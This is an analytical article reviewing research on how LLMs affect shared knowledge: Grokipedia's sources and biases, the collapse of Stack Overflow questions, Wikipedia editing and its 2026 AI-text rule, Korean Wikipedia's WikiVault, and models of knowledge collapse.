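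Grokipedia articles without the notice were typically 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's, judged by their outlines. Grokipedia also cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, in a different mix.

| Triedman and Mantzarlis, October 2025 | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
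| Articles citing at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more on an outside reliability scale | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| News outlets among the 100 most cited sites | 40 | 29 |
| Academic sites among the 100 most cited | 2 | 19 |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list of good sources is partly circular, so the outside scale is an important check. It shows a smaller difference in the same direction. An article with more footnotes is also more likely to contain at least one bad one. Blacklisted sites made up only about 0.1 percent of Grokipedia's citations, but 42 of those citations went to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars. Wikipedia cited neither site. Grokipedia's academic sources count in its favour. Wikipedia's rules prefer secondary sources, and its editors rely heavily on the news.

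Some of Grokipedia's errors came from poor sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, writes that her entry included the claim that her former team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. The claim was false and came from a source she calls a crank. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its critics, also traced several errors to poor sources. In *Grokipedia*, he writes that the system lacks the judgement to doubt a source when others contradict it. In passages that differed from Wikipedia, PolitiFact found additions with no reference, additions that their references did not support, and misleading or opinionated claims.

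In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) checks Grokipedia's coverage of his own life a year after the site's launch. He counts 32 errors in its 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. Only seven of the 32 looked like pure invention. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. Adair also faults Wikipedia for dwelling on trivial events in his career and including no criticism of his work, and he thinks its editors could use AI to find obscure details. One biography is a very small sample, though Adair is unusually well placed to check it.

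### The charge that Wikipedia is biased

Musk built Grokipedia because he considers Wikipedia too liberal. He has called it "Wokepedia" and an extension of the established media's propaganda. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales called Musk's claims "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*.

There is some evidence that Wikipedia leans left. In 2018, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that its articles on American politics leaned further towards the Democrats than those in the Encyclopaedia Britannica. In 2024, David Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia used somewhat more negative language about right-wing public figures than about left-wing ones. He saw traces of the same pattern in OpenAI's models. That would fit the idea that the models picked up the slant from Wikipedia, although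 they were also trained on newspapers with the same slant.

Describing someone more negatively isn't bias if that person did worse things, and Rozado's method can't tell whether that is the reason. Greenstein and Zhu also found that the difference from Britannica shrank in articles that editors had revised many times, so Wikipedia's process seems to correct some of its slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reviews research that describes Wikipedia as neutral overall but less so on politics. In one study it includes, both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. The charge therefore has some merit on political subjects, but it doesn't justify treating Wikipedia as propaganda.

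Much of the dispute over bias is about which sources to trust. An encyclopedia that relies on mainstream newspapers will seem neutral to people who trust them and slanted to people who don't, and counting words can't show who is right.

### Stretching the political spectrum

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measures the political lean of biographies in Wikipedia and Grokipedia on the same scale. For each sentence in a biography, a language model estimates the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The biography's lean is the average difference between the two. For example, Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence opens by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the model estimates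 that its author almost certainly supports conservatives.

In February 2026, 89 percent of 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. The 590 Democratic biographies hardly moved on average. That looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found a better explanation when they added each politician's voting record. In November they had records for 1,022 people who had served in Congress, scored from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two encyclopedias came to roughly

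shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 is 0.18 further right, and its biography of a liberal with a score of −0.5 is about 0.05 further left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Democrats' scores are spread around that point, so their biographies show no average shift. On both sites, biographies of more conservative people read as more conservative, but this lean rises 2.08 times as steeply with the subject's score on Grokipedia.

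Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideology but doesn't favour a party. They suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. The rightward shift of 0.067 at the midpoint of the scale complicates their conclusion, as Democrats with scores above −0.3 also move to the right. However, few members of Congress are near the midpoint, and a score of zero isn't defined as neutral.

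They also looked for signs of the owner's interests. In races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000, Republican biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 in similar races without its money. With only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

The classifier doesn't distinguish support for a position from a description of it, so a longer account of a conservative's views will look more conservative even if it is fair. But length doesn't seem to explain the result, since the ratio was similar among the articles closest in length. This is still the clearest case of a model enlarging a pattern in its source. The evidence covers one product, whose owner had announced what he wanted changed, and is weak evidence of how another model would rewrite the same biographies.

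### Who can correct it

Readers of Grokipedia can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By early 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) sees the project as a return to an older, top-down model.

Grokipedia's review of readers' suggested edits failed in the spring. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion after late April, with about 13,000 still waiting. Readers had asked Grokipedia to record that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June, but the change had still not been made by August. A mass rewrite in March had also corrupted the logs, so that suggestions Grok had accepted now appeared as rejected, even where the new text was in the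 article.

Grokipedia had grown to about 6 million articles by then, but its readership is hard to judge. Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the site in June 2026, while the site's own counter showed 83 million views since launch for the article on Barack Obama, most of which can't have been people reading the page.

Adair reports that updates resumed in late September and the site still shows readers much less about its edits than Wikipedia does. Koch and Posztos collected the biographies again on 8 November. Among the politicians they had measured in February, the average shift was 0.125 for Republicans and zero for Democrats, almost exactly as before.

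## Records of who still writes and edits

Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites keep public records of who posted what and when, so researchers can check whether people have contributed less since LLMs became popular. The largest decline is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions without pay.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Activity on the site was falling before ChatGPT existed. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) report that weekly posts (questions and answers) fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they had fallen to about 40,000, a drop that would previously have taken two to three years.

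To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two of them, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two are for mathematics, which the free ChatGPT of the time handled badly. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15 percent over the six months and were down about 25 percent by the end. The researchers call 25 percent a lower bound, because the comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too. But the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow in those months, so ChatGPT's true effect could be smaller.

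In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) counted questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023. They compared the change after ChatGPT's release with the change over the same dates a year earlier, which accounts for a steady decline but not an accelerating one. Questions fell markedly, especially on topics such as Python, where there was plenty of public code to train a model on. Daily visits to the site also fell by about 12 percent relative to a weighted mix of other websites whose traffic had closely matched its own before the release.

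The two studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the people still asking questions had increasingly old accounts, so newer users must have dropped out faster. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience, from first-time posters to people with more than 100 posts. Part of the difference may come from what they counted, because experienced users write many of the answers and will write fewer when there are fewer questions, even if they are still willing to answer.

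Both studies cover ChatGPT's first few months, when it ran on models far weaker than today's. Since then, new questions have almost stopped.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

PPC Land (2026) took these totals from the site's public database in August. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports 969 questions for September 2026, down more than 99 percent from 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month. The monthly counts are not exact. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions, while Cornelißen's later count is 1,705. The database leaves out deleted questions, but deletions should make a later count lower. The discrepancy is small compared with the fall since 2014.

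The effect of AI on the later fall is harder to estimate, because few comparable sites are now unaffected by good LLMs. Stack Overflow also had a reputation for hostile moderation. PPC Land cites research in which 49 percent of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle, such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. But people complained about this for years while still asking more than a million questions a year, so hostile moderation can't explain the timing of the fall. It may help explain why users left so readily once they had somewhere else to ask.

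In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at which questions disappeared first. They used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easier questions declined mainly on subjects with many earlier questions, where models had the most to learn from. Subjects too new to have many earlier questions, such as how to connect a program to OpenAI's models, grew.

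Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a shrinking total. If the Python shares held across the site, the number of advanced questions fell by more than 80 percent, from about 16,000 in November 2022 (15 percent of 109,120) to about 2,200 in December 2025 (54 percent of 4,166).

The company behind Stack Overflow disagrees that the site is dying. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argued in October 2026 that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers still exists, and the number of new questions doesn't measure how many people read the old ones. But software changes quickly, so an archive that gets fewer than a thousand new questions a month will cover less and less of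 what programmers use.

### Why Reddit has held up better

Reddit is a discussion site made up of many thousands of communities. Burtch and colleagues applied their method to the communities on the same programming topics and found no decline.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, on subjects such as law, tax and computer trouble. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants, where most posts are photos, projects and chat that a model can't easily replace. Between the winter and spring before ChatGPT and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. The confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent, but that is partly because the estimate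 happened to be positive, and the researchers calculated that their design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 percent or more.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched on each of 66 earlier dates. Comparisons between different types of community often produced "effects" as large as the published ones, although ChatGPT did not yet exist. For instance, communities for idle curiosity lost 18 percent of their posts relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate. They argue that existing trends like this could have been mistaken for an effect of AI in earlier studies, including both 2024 papers on Stack Overflow. This is a fair concern about an estimate of 15 or 25 percent, but it casts much less doubt on the conclusion that Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions.

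AI search may have increased discussion on Reddit. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared ordinary and adult-content communities, 105,012 in total, before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. AI Overviews can cite the ordinary communities but not the adult ones, which still appear in normal search results. Ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, or 12.0 percent, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. The number of new posts showed no clear change.

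Comments in the average ordinary community rose from about 105 to 115 a day, while those in the average adult community fell from 32 to 29. That fall accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated gain, so anything else that reduced commenting in adult communities would inflate the estimate. Reddit was also expanding automatic translation of its posts at the time, which may have brought in new commenters. The result for comments holds only if any later drift between the two groups stays below 30 percent of the largest drift before August 2024, a smaller margin than in the Wikipedia traffic study.

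Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to what people want from a page. A summary can replace a page that states a fact, but someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may see a Reddit thread cited in the summary and go on to read it. Communities built on opinion and experience did gain more, with 17.6 extra comments a day compared with 7.7 for factual ones. That difference vanished after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, though both kinds of community still had between four and five more comments a day than the comparison predicts. People may have started asking Google their follow-up questions instead.

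Burtch and colleagues offer another explanation, that Reddit's users know one another better and come partly for company. Stack Overflow is also much stricter about what people may ask, and it covers programming, which is among the things LLMs do best. But Reddit's programming communities held up in the same months, so the subject alone can't explain the contrast. The sites differ in so many ways that we can't tell from these studies which difference matters most.

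Post counts could also stay steady as people leave if AI-written posts replace theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by scoring 274,411 posts with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model. AI-written text tends to be more predictable. They estimate that the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to offset even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit. Among comments, the AI-written share did not rise more in advice communities than in hobby ones.

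### Wikipedia's editors

Contributions to Wikipedia may not follow the same pattern as those to Stack Overflow. Asking a question on Stack Overflow is a contribution, so the site loses one immediately when a programmer asks a chatbot instead. Someone who reads an AI summary instead of a Wikipedia article usually wasn't going to edit the article. Any harm to editing should come more slowly, as fewer readers lead to fewer new editors.

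Editing also began to decline long before LLMs. Reeves and colleagues report that edits to English Wikipedia's articles peaked around 2007 and had fallen 55 percent by July 2025, while the number of people editing articles each month had fallen 69 percent. Policy discussions declined the most, with 78 percent fewer edits and 78 percent fewer participants. On most types of page, the most active 1 percent of editors now do a larger share of the work.

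Editors have also become more specialised. Reeves and colleagues treated each editing session as a sequence of moves between articles, talk pages and policy pages. They calculated how many edits it takes before the type of page an editor started on no longer helps predict which type they are editing. The number rose from under two in Wikipedia's early days to more than five in 2025. If people who write articles rarely visit the pages where editors make policy, a few specialists make decisions for everyone, and each of them is harder to replace.

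The size of these declines is uncertain because the underlying edit count is wrong. The paper reports 18.2 billion edits to the English edition since 2001, but all language editions together now receive about 15 million edits a month, and at that rate 18.2 billion would take a century. If the dataset includes each edit several times, the percentages could still be right, but only if the error is the same in every year and on every type of page.

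The paper's test of LLMs covers coordination, not article writing. After ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages fell 22 percent and edits to policy discussions 25 percent relative to article edits. Neither showed a lasting change in trend. However, the calculation is

measured effect = change on coordination pages − change on articles

so if ChatGPT had reduced both by 10 percent, the measured effect would be zero. The same problem affects the results for newcomers. Relative to articles, the number of new editors rose 44 percent on talk pages and 53 percent on the pages where editors write to one another. More newcomers may have joined in the conversation, or fewer may have edited articles.

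No study has yet established that LLMs have reduced the number of people who write Wikipedia. The closest evidence is the drop in editing that Lyu and colleagues found on articles resembling ChatGPT's output, but their method would not detect a general decline. Reeves and colleagues cite research by Wagner and Jiang, who found that readership and the number of contributors are related. This fits the reader-contributor loop, but the correlation doesn't establish that losing readers causes the loss of editors, since a big news event, for example, brings in both.

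### AI-written text and the March 2026 rule

Editors also have to deal with people who contribute AI-generated text. The best-known estimate of how common this is comes from Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff, who ran two detectors on Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set the detectors to flag only 1 percent of articles written before ChatGPT's release, which are almost certainly human work. At that setting, the detectors flagged just over 5 percent of new English articles and a smaller share of those in German, French and Italian.

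The true share of AI-written articles depends on how many the detectors miss, so the correction used earlier for audits of AI answers applies here too. With 5 percent of articles flagged, and 1 percent of human-written articles flagged by mistake, the true share is about 4.5 percent if the detectors catch nine in ten AI-written articles and about 8 percent if they catch half. Chatbot drafts that people edit before posting are harder to catch. Huang and colleagues estimated in 2025, from changes in word frequencies, that LLMs had affected about 1 to 2 percent of the text in some subject areas. Both figures are old, and neither measures how much of the text was wrong.

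A detector of machine-written text can be useful for comparing averages across many posts but still be unfair to individual writers. Ibrahim and Zaki note that detectors too often flag the work of non-native English writers as machine-written, and Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably tell human Reddit comments from machine-written ones. To avoid this problem, they compared average scores instead of labelling individual posts. Wikipedia's editors can't do this because they have to decide whether to delete particular articles.

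English Wikipedia's rules on AI text became stricter in stages. Volunteers organised a project to find and clean up AI-written text. Editors then agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it was plainly unreviewed LLM output, for example if it contained a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to publications that don't exist. In March 2026, editors prohibited using LLMs to write or rewrite article text.

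The rule has two main exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language edition if they know both languages well enough to check the result. Under the rule, style alone should not be grounds for punishing anyone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

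The editors' main reason is that LLM text often breaks Wikipedia's existing policies, above all the one on verifiability. The volume of text makes this worse. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the concern that contributors can now produce text faster than volunteers can review it. An LLM can generate an article in seconds, but checking 20 footnotes can take an afternoon. Reviewers also used to recognize articles that needed attention by their clumsy prose and missing footnotes, but an LLM's draft looks finished even when its facts are wrong.

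According to Song and colleagues' summary, Zhou and colleagues found in interviews that LLMs made difficult editing tasks easier to attempt but left editors to judge the results. Experienced editors could do that, but beginners had to do it before they had learned how.

### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia built an LLM into its editing tools. One of its editors estimates that it has about 10 percent as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5 percent as many active contributors. Much of its growth therefore depends on translation, which is slow because an article contains links, footnotes and formatting templates that work differently in each edition.

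WikiVault, released in spring 2025, does much of this work automatically. An editor picks all or part of an English article. The tool finds Korean equivalents for the links and templates in that text, has an LLM translate it, and repairs the formatting. The editor sees both versions side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes it. WikiVault can also draft a new article from web sources, but editors rarely use this because many of the sources it finds are blogs that Wikipedia does not accept.

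A Korean editor led the design of the tool, and Wikimedia Korea, the local association of Wikipedia supporters, paid for it. They deliberately made it a little hard to find by requiring users to switch it on in their settings. Every edit made with the tool carries a visible tag, so Song and colleagues could measure its effects directly instead of relying on a detector.

Only 55 people used WikiVault during the study period, which ended in February 2026, and nearly 80 percent of them had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it. They used it to create 7,607 articles, an average of 138 each. These made up 11.1 percent of all new pages, and the tool's users added 27 percent of all new text with it. One editor finally translated an article they had been meaning to get to for two decades. These contributions are the best evidence that LLMs can help volunteer projects as well as harm them.

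Song and colleagues did not check the articles' accuracy, so their quality is less clear. They compared each article with a similar one that nobody had edited with WikiVault. New WikiVault articles were 68 percent longer than the comparison articles at creation and 65 percent longer 12 weeks later. They had about 30 percent more readers in the first two weeks, but only about half as many by weeks 11 and 12. Existing articles that editors expanded with the tool were 9.1 times as long as their counterparts in the week of the edit and 2.6 times as long four weeks later. Few of these articles lost any text after the first week, which makes such a steep drop odd and the 9.1 figure hard to interpret.

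Longer articles are not necessarily more accurate, and WikiVault can import mistakes along with the text. One user told the researchers that working with the tool means starting by assuming that the English article's sources are sound. The audit by Walden and colleagues suggests that this assumption is often too generous. An editor who translates an unsupported claim along with its footnote repeats the claim in another language and makes it look better established than it is.

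Reviewing the translations soon became a problem. Some users compared several versions line by line, while one usually published at once and planned to check later. New WikiVault articles were almost 14 percentage points more likely than comparison articles to have text removed in the week they appeared, which suggests that they needed more repair. By the time of the interviews, the edition's category for unreviewed translations held 3,366 articles. Volunteers formed a team to review them. Some participants feared a complete ban on AI, and one proposed limiting daily use instead. The community adopted a daily limit for each user on 23 February 2026.

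Korean editors also worried that their encyclopedia would become a copy of the English one. One said that more colleagues now treated English Wikipedia's style and structure as correct. This editor also had to revise Central Asian names because the English articles used spellings derived from Russian. The community responded by holding writing events on Korean subjects, and one editor travelled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and collect material. Song and colleagues found that the amount of new text on subjects without an English article stayed fairly stable, so translation does not seem to have displaced local writing so far.

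The interviews probably make WikiVault look better than a broader sample would. All ten interviewees had used it, so the interviews leave out editors who avoided it. One interviewee later became a co-author but did not analyse their own interview. The tool also did not bring in many new people. It depends on reviewers who learned Korean Wikipedia's standards by writing and translating by hand, and it is unclear where new reviewers will come from if newcomers start with WikiVault.

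English Wikipedia's rule also allows translation by people who can check the result. The two approaches differ mostly in scale and visibility. Korean editors can see which articles came from the tool, count how many still need checking, and slow production when reviewers fall behind.

### Small-language editions

Korean Wikipedia has thousands of active editors each month. Many smaller editions have only a few, and some have no editor who speaks the language well. Anyone can paste machine-translated text into such an edition, and it may stay there for years.

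Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia's roughly 1,500 articles, many of them with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, a German student of Greenlandic, discovered this when he took over running the edition. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and eventually asked the Wikimedia movement to close the edition, and it agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40 and 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These are estimates by people who know the editions well, not counts from a systematic sample.

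This also happens without machine translation. In 2020 a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, often by using a dictionary to replace English words one at a time. Nobody had stopped it for years because so few Scots speakers were editing. LLMs and translation software mainly let people make such mistakes much faster.

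Bad text in a small Wikipedia edition can do more damage than the same text in English, because developers have little else in that language to train on. Judah cites German research from 2022 that found Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages. If a translation program produces a nonexistent Greenlandic word and someone publishes the result on Wikipedia, a developer may train a model on the page as if it were real Greenlandic. That model can then use the word in further translations, which someone may also post on Wikipedia.

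Researchers have not measured how often this cycle occurs or how much worse it makes the models. Developers could reduce the risk by training only on pages that fluent speakers have checked, but in the smallest languages that might leave almost nothing to train on. Wikipedia editions in these languages lack the most articles and have the fewest people to review new ones, so a tool like WikiVault may be both most tempting and least safe there.

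## Mathematical models of a shared archive under AI use

Edit and question counts measure past activity on a site, but they aren't enough to predict whether a small loss of readers will grow, because that depends on how readers, editors and AI systems affect one another. A mathematical model states those effects explicitly, so anyone can see which assumptions lead the archive to grow and which lead it to decline. Its predictions about the real Wikipedia are only as reliable as the measurements behind its assumptions.

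### A small reader-contributor loop

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an encyclopedia has 1,000 active editors. Each editor's work attracts 5,000 readers a month, one reader in 100,000 becomes an editor, and 4 percent of editors leave each month. Then

editors next month = editors × (1 − 0.04 + 5,000 × 0.00001)

The bracket equals 1.01, so the number of editors grows by 1 percent a month. Now suppose AI answers reduce the number of readers and nothing else changes.

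| Readers lost to AI answers | Monthly change in editors | Editors after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0% | 1,817 |
| 10% | +0.5% | 1,349 |
| 20% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30% | −0.5% | 740 |

At a loss of 20 percent, new editors exactly replace those who leave. If the loss is slightly larger, the number of editors falls, and the decline reinforces itself because fewer editors attract fewer readers.

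The result depends heavily on which readers leave. If they were only a third as likely as the average reader to become editors, losing 30 percent of readers would reduce the number of recruits by only 10 percent, and the encyclopedia would keep growing. Rates also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Editing on English Wikipedia, for example, began to decline around 2007, long before LLM chatbots.

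### Five variables and a gate

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) also accounts for AI-written text and learning. Its model tracks five quantities: the size of an archive (K), its average quality (q), the skill of an LLM (θ), the skill of the people who use both (H), and the volume of questions they ask the LLM (Q). The LLM improves by training on the archive and on user feedback. People learn from both the archive and the LLM, and ask the LLM fewer questions as they become more skilled.

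The size of the archive follows this equation:

growth of K = h · H + m · Q · g(a) − δ · K

The human coefficient h converts human skill into new pages, and the AI coefficient m does the same for questions to the LLM. δ is the share of the archive that becomes obsolete or disappears each month. g(a) is the gate, meaning the share of AI text that moderators let in:

g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (a − a₀)))

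Here a is the accuracy of the LLM's answers, a₀ is the accuracy at which half of them are admitted to the archive, and κ is how sharply moderators distinguish good answers from bad ones. If κ is 10 and accuracy is 0.6, raising a₀ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the share admitted from 73 to 12 percent. English Wikipedia's March 2026 rule is an attempt to reduce that share to almost zero.

Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine sets of conditions.

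| Conditions | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| No AI | Size, quality and human skill rise slowly |
| Human coefficient well above AI coefficient; people learn mainly from the archive | Larger archive and higher human skill, slightly lower quality |
| The same with a stricter gate | Higher quality and LLM skill, smaller archive |
| AI coefficient well above human coefficient | Quality and LLM skill fall, human skill stalls |
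| People learn mainly from the LLM | Human skill and quality stop rising |
| Both of the last two | Quality, human skill and LLM skill all fall |
| Both in a milder form, with a stricter gate | Quality levels off, human and LLM skill rise |
| Both, with much stronger training on user feedback | LLM skill rises while quality falls |
| High AI coefficient, very weak gate, and questions that surge when skill drops | Repeated booms and slumps |

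Some of these outcomes follow directly from the chosen numbers. The LLM's accuracy is the archive's quality multiplied by a skill factor, and in all nine simulations that factor cannot exceed 0.73. AI text is therefore always less accurate than the archive's average, and every AI page added lowers the archive's quality. The simulations cannot represent an LLM that checks sources better than a typical editor.

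The paper also credits the stricter gate with preventing collapse, but that simulation also used a human coefficient five times as high as in the collapsing case (0.25 instead of 0.05) and a lower AI coefficient (0.3 instead of 0.5). The second and third rows of the table are a better test because they differ only in the gate. In that comparison, the stricter gate raises the archive's quality but reduces its size.

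### What the Wikipedia fit measures

Nettasinghe and Zhao then fitted the size equation to English Wikipedia, separately for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

| Fitted value | March 2020–November 2022 | December 2022–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human coefficient (h) | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| AI coefficient (m) | Almost 0 | 0.96 |
| Monthly decay (δ) | 0.41% | Almost 0 |

They take this as a sign that AI additions rose while human input declined. But the fit uses no data on AI-written text. Its three inputs are the number of new pages each month, the number of editors with at least five edits, and the number of page views by human readers. The "AI" term is Wikipedia's own page views multiplied by the gate, whose value comes from assumptions about LLM skill. The assumed skill starts at the same level in March 2020 as in December 2022.

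The AI coefficient therefore measures how closely new pages follow readership after controlling for the number of editors. Many things other than AI could raise it. Page views are also an odd proxy for chatbot use, because people who get their answers from AI tend to visit Wikipedia less, so the measure would fall if AI use grew at Wikipedia's expense.

The AI coefficient (0.96) and the human coefficient (0.22) have different units, so the larger AI coefficient does not mean that AI now writes more than people do. The human coefficient is the number of new pages per active editor, while the AI coefficient is the number of new pages per million page views, before the gate is applied. With illustrative round figures of 40,000 editors, 7 billion monthly views and a gate of 0.4, the human term gives about 9,000 pages a month and the AI term about 2,700.

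The fall in the human coefficient is doubtful too, because the fitted decay fell at the same time. The earlier fit's decay of 0.41 percent a month would remove about 25,000 of some six million articles each month, so that fit needs a lot of human input just to offset the loss. The later fit has almost no loss to offset. Nettasinghe and Zhao tried a single decay rate for both periods and report that the later coefficients barely changed. They don't report the earlier human coefficient from that test, which would show whether the fall is real.

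Another of their checks suggests that the fit can't separate the two channels well. In the main version, the assumed gate never lets in more than about 55 percent of AI text. When the gate was fully opened, the AI coefficient rose to 1.10, although it should have become much smaller because each page view then counts for more.

The AI coefficient came out near zero for the period before ChatGPT, as it should have, which counts in the paper's favour. However, that was the lowest value the researchers allowed. Without that limit, the best fit may have been negative, which would make no sense as a measure of AI writing.

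Nettasinghe and Zhao call the exercise a proof of concept and say it is not "a causal test". To separate the channels, researchers would need to count AI-assisted pages directly, for example with tags like those on WikiVault edits or with detectors with known error rates. To attribute the change to ChatGPT, they would also need a comparison group that ChatGPT affected less.

### When more accurate advice reduces public knowledge

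*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models why people might stop contributing to shared knowledge. Good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor has to understand bonds and know when they will need the money. People usually learn both through the same effort, but they are rewarded mainly for learning about their own situation. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but would gain very little from publishing a clear explanation of it, even though that would help many other engineers.

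Now suppose an AI agent can diagnose the bug. Using it saves the engineer time, so it is a sensible choice. But engineers who investigate less also add less to what everybody knows. Each person's contribution is too small to affect their own future, so nobody takes the loss into account.

In the model, X is the precision of general knowledge, so a higher X means less uncertainty. It changes from one generation to the next as follows:

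1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ · I · e) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose X is 5, people contribute another 5, and Σ² is 0.1. Then 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 1/0.2 = 5. If AI advice cuts the contribution to 2, X falls towards 3.6. In the full model it falls further, because knowing one's own situation is less useful with less general knowledge, so people put in even less effort.

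Whether general knowledge can vanish depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its marginal benefit changes by 1 percent. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent fall in the benefit cuts effort by 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). Below the threshold, even a tiny stock of knowledge recovers to a stable level, although more accurate AI lowers that level. Above it, a society can end up with either a high level of knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. If AI advice passes a critical accuracy in this case, knowledge vanishes regardless of the starting level.

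Long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some point and then falls, whether elasticity is above or below 4, though for some parameter values it may fall from the start. Improving AI advice helps a lot when the advice is poor but adds little once it is good, while losing general knowledge does more harm the less of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve welfare by making AI advice less accurate. In their model, helping more people pool what they learn always improves welfare.

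The AI in the basic model gives only personal advice. Tools that spread general knowledge count as better pooling, which is beneficial. A chatbot that explains the surveys of Everest is closer to this second kind of tool. In an extension where AI does both, the harmful result holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly as advice gets better. The model therefore fits Stack Overflow, where people ask about their own bugs, better than it fits an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia.

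In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that an AI aggregator that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across many settings, and that replacing specialised local aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

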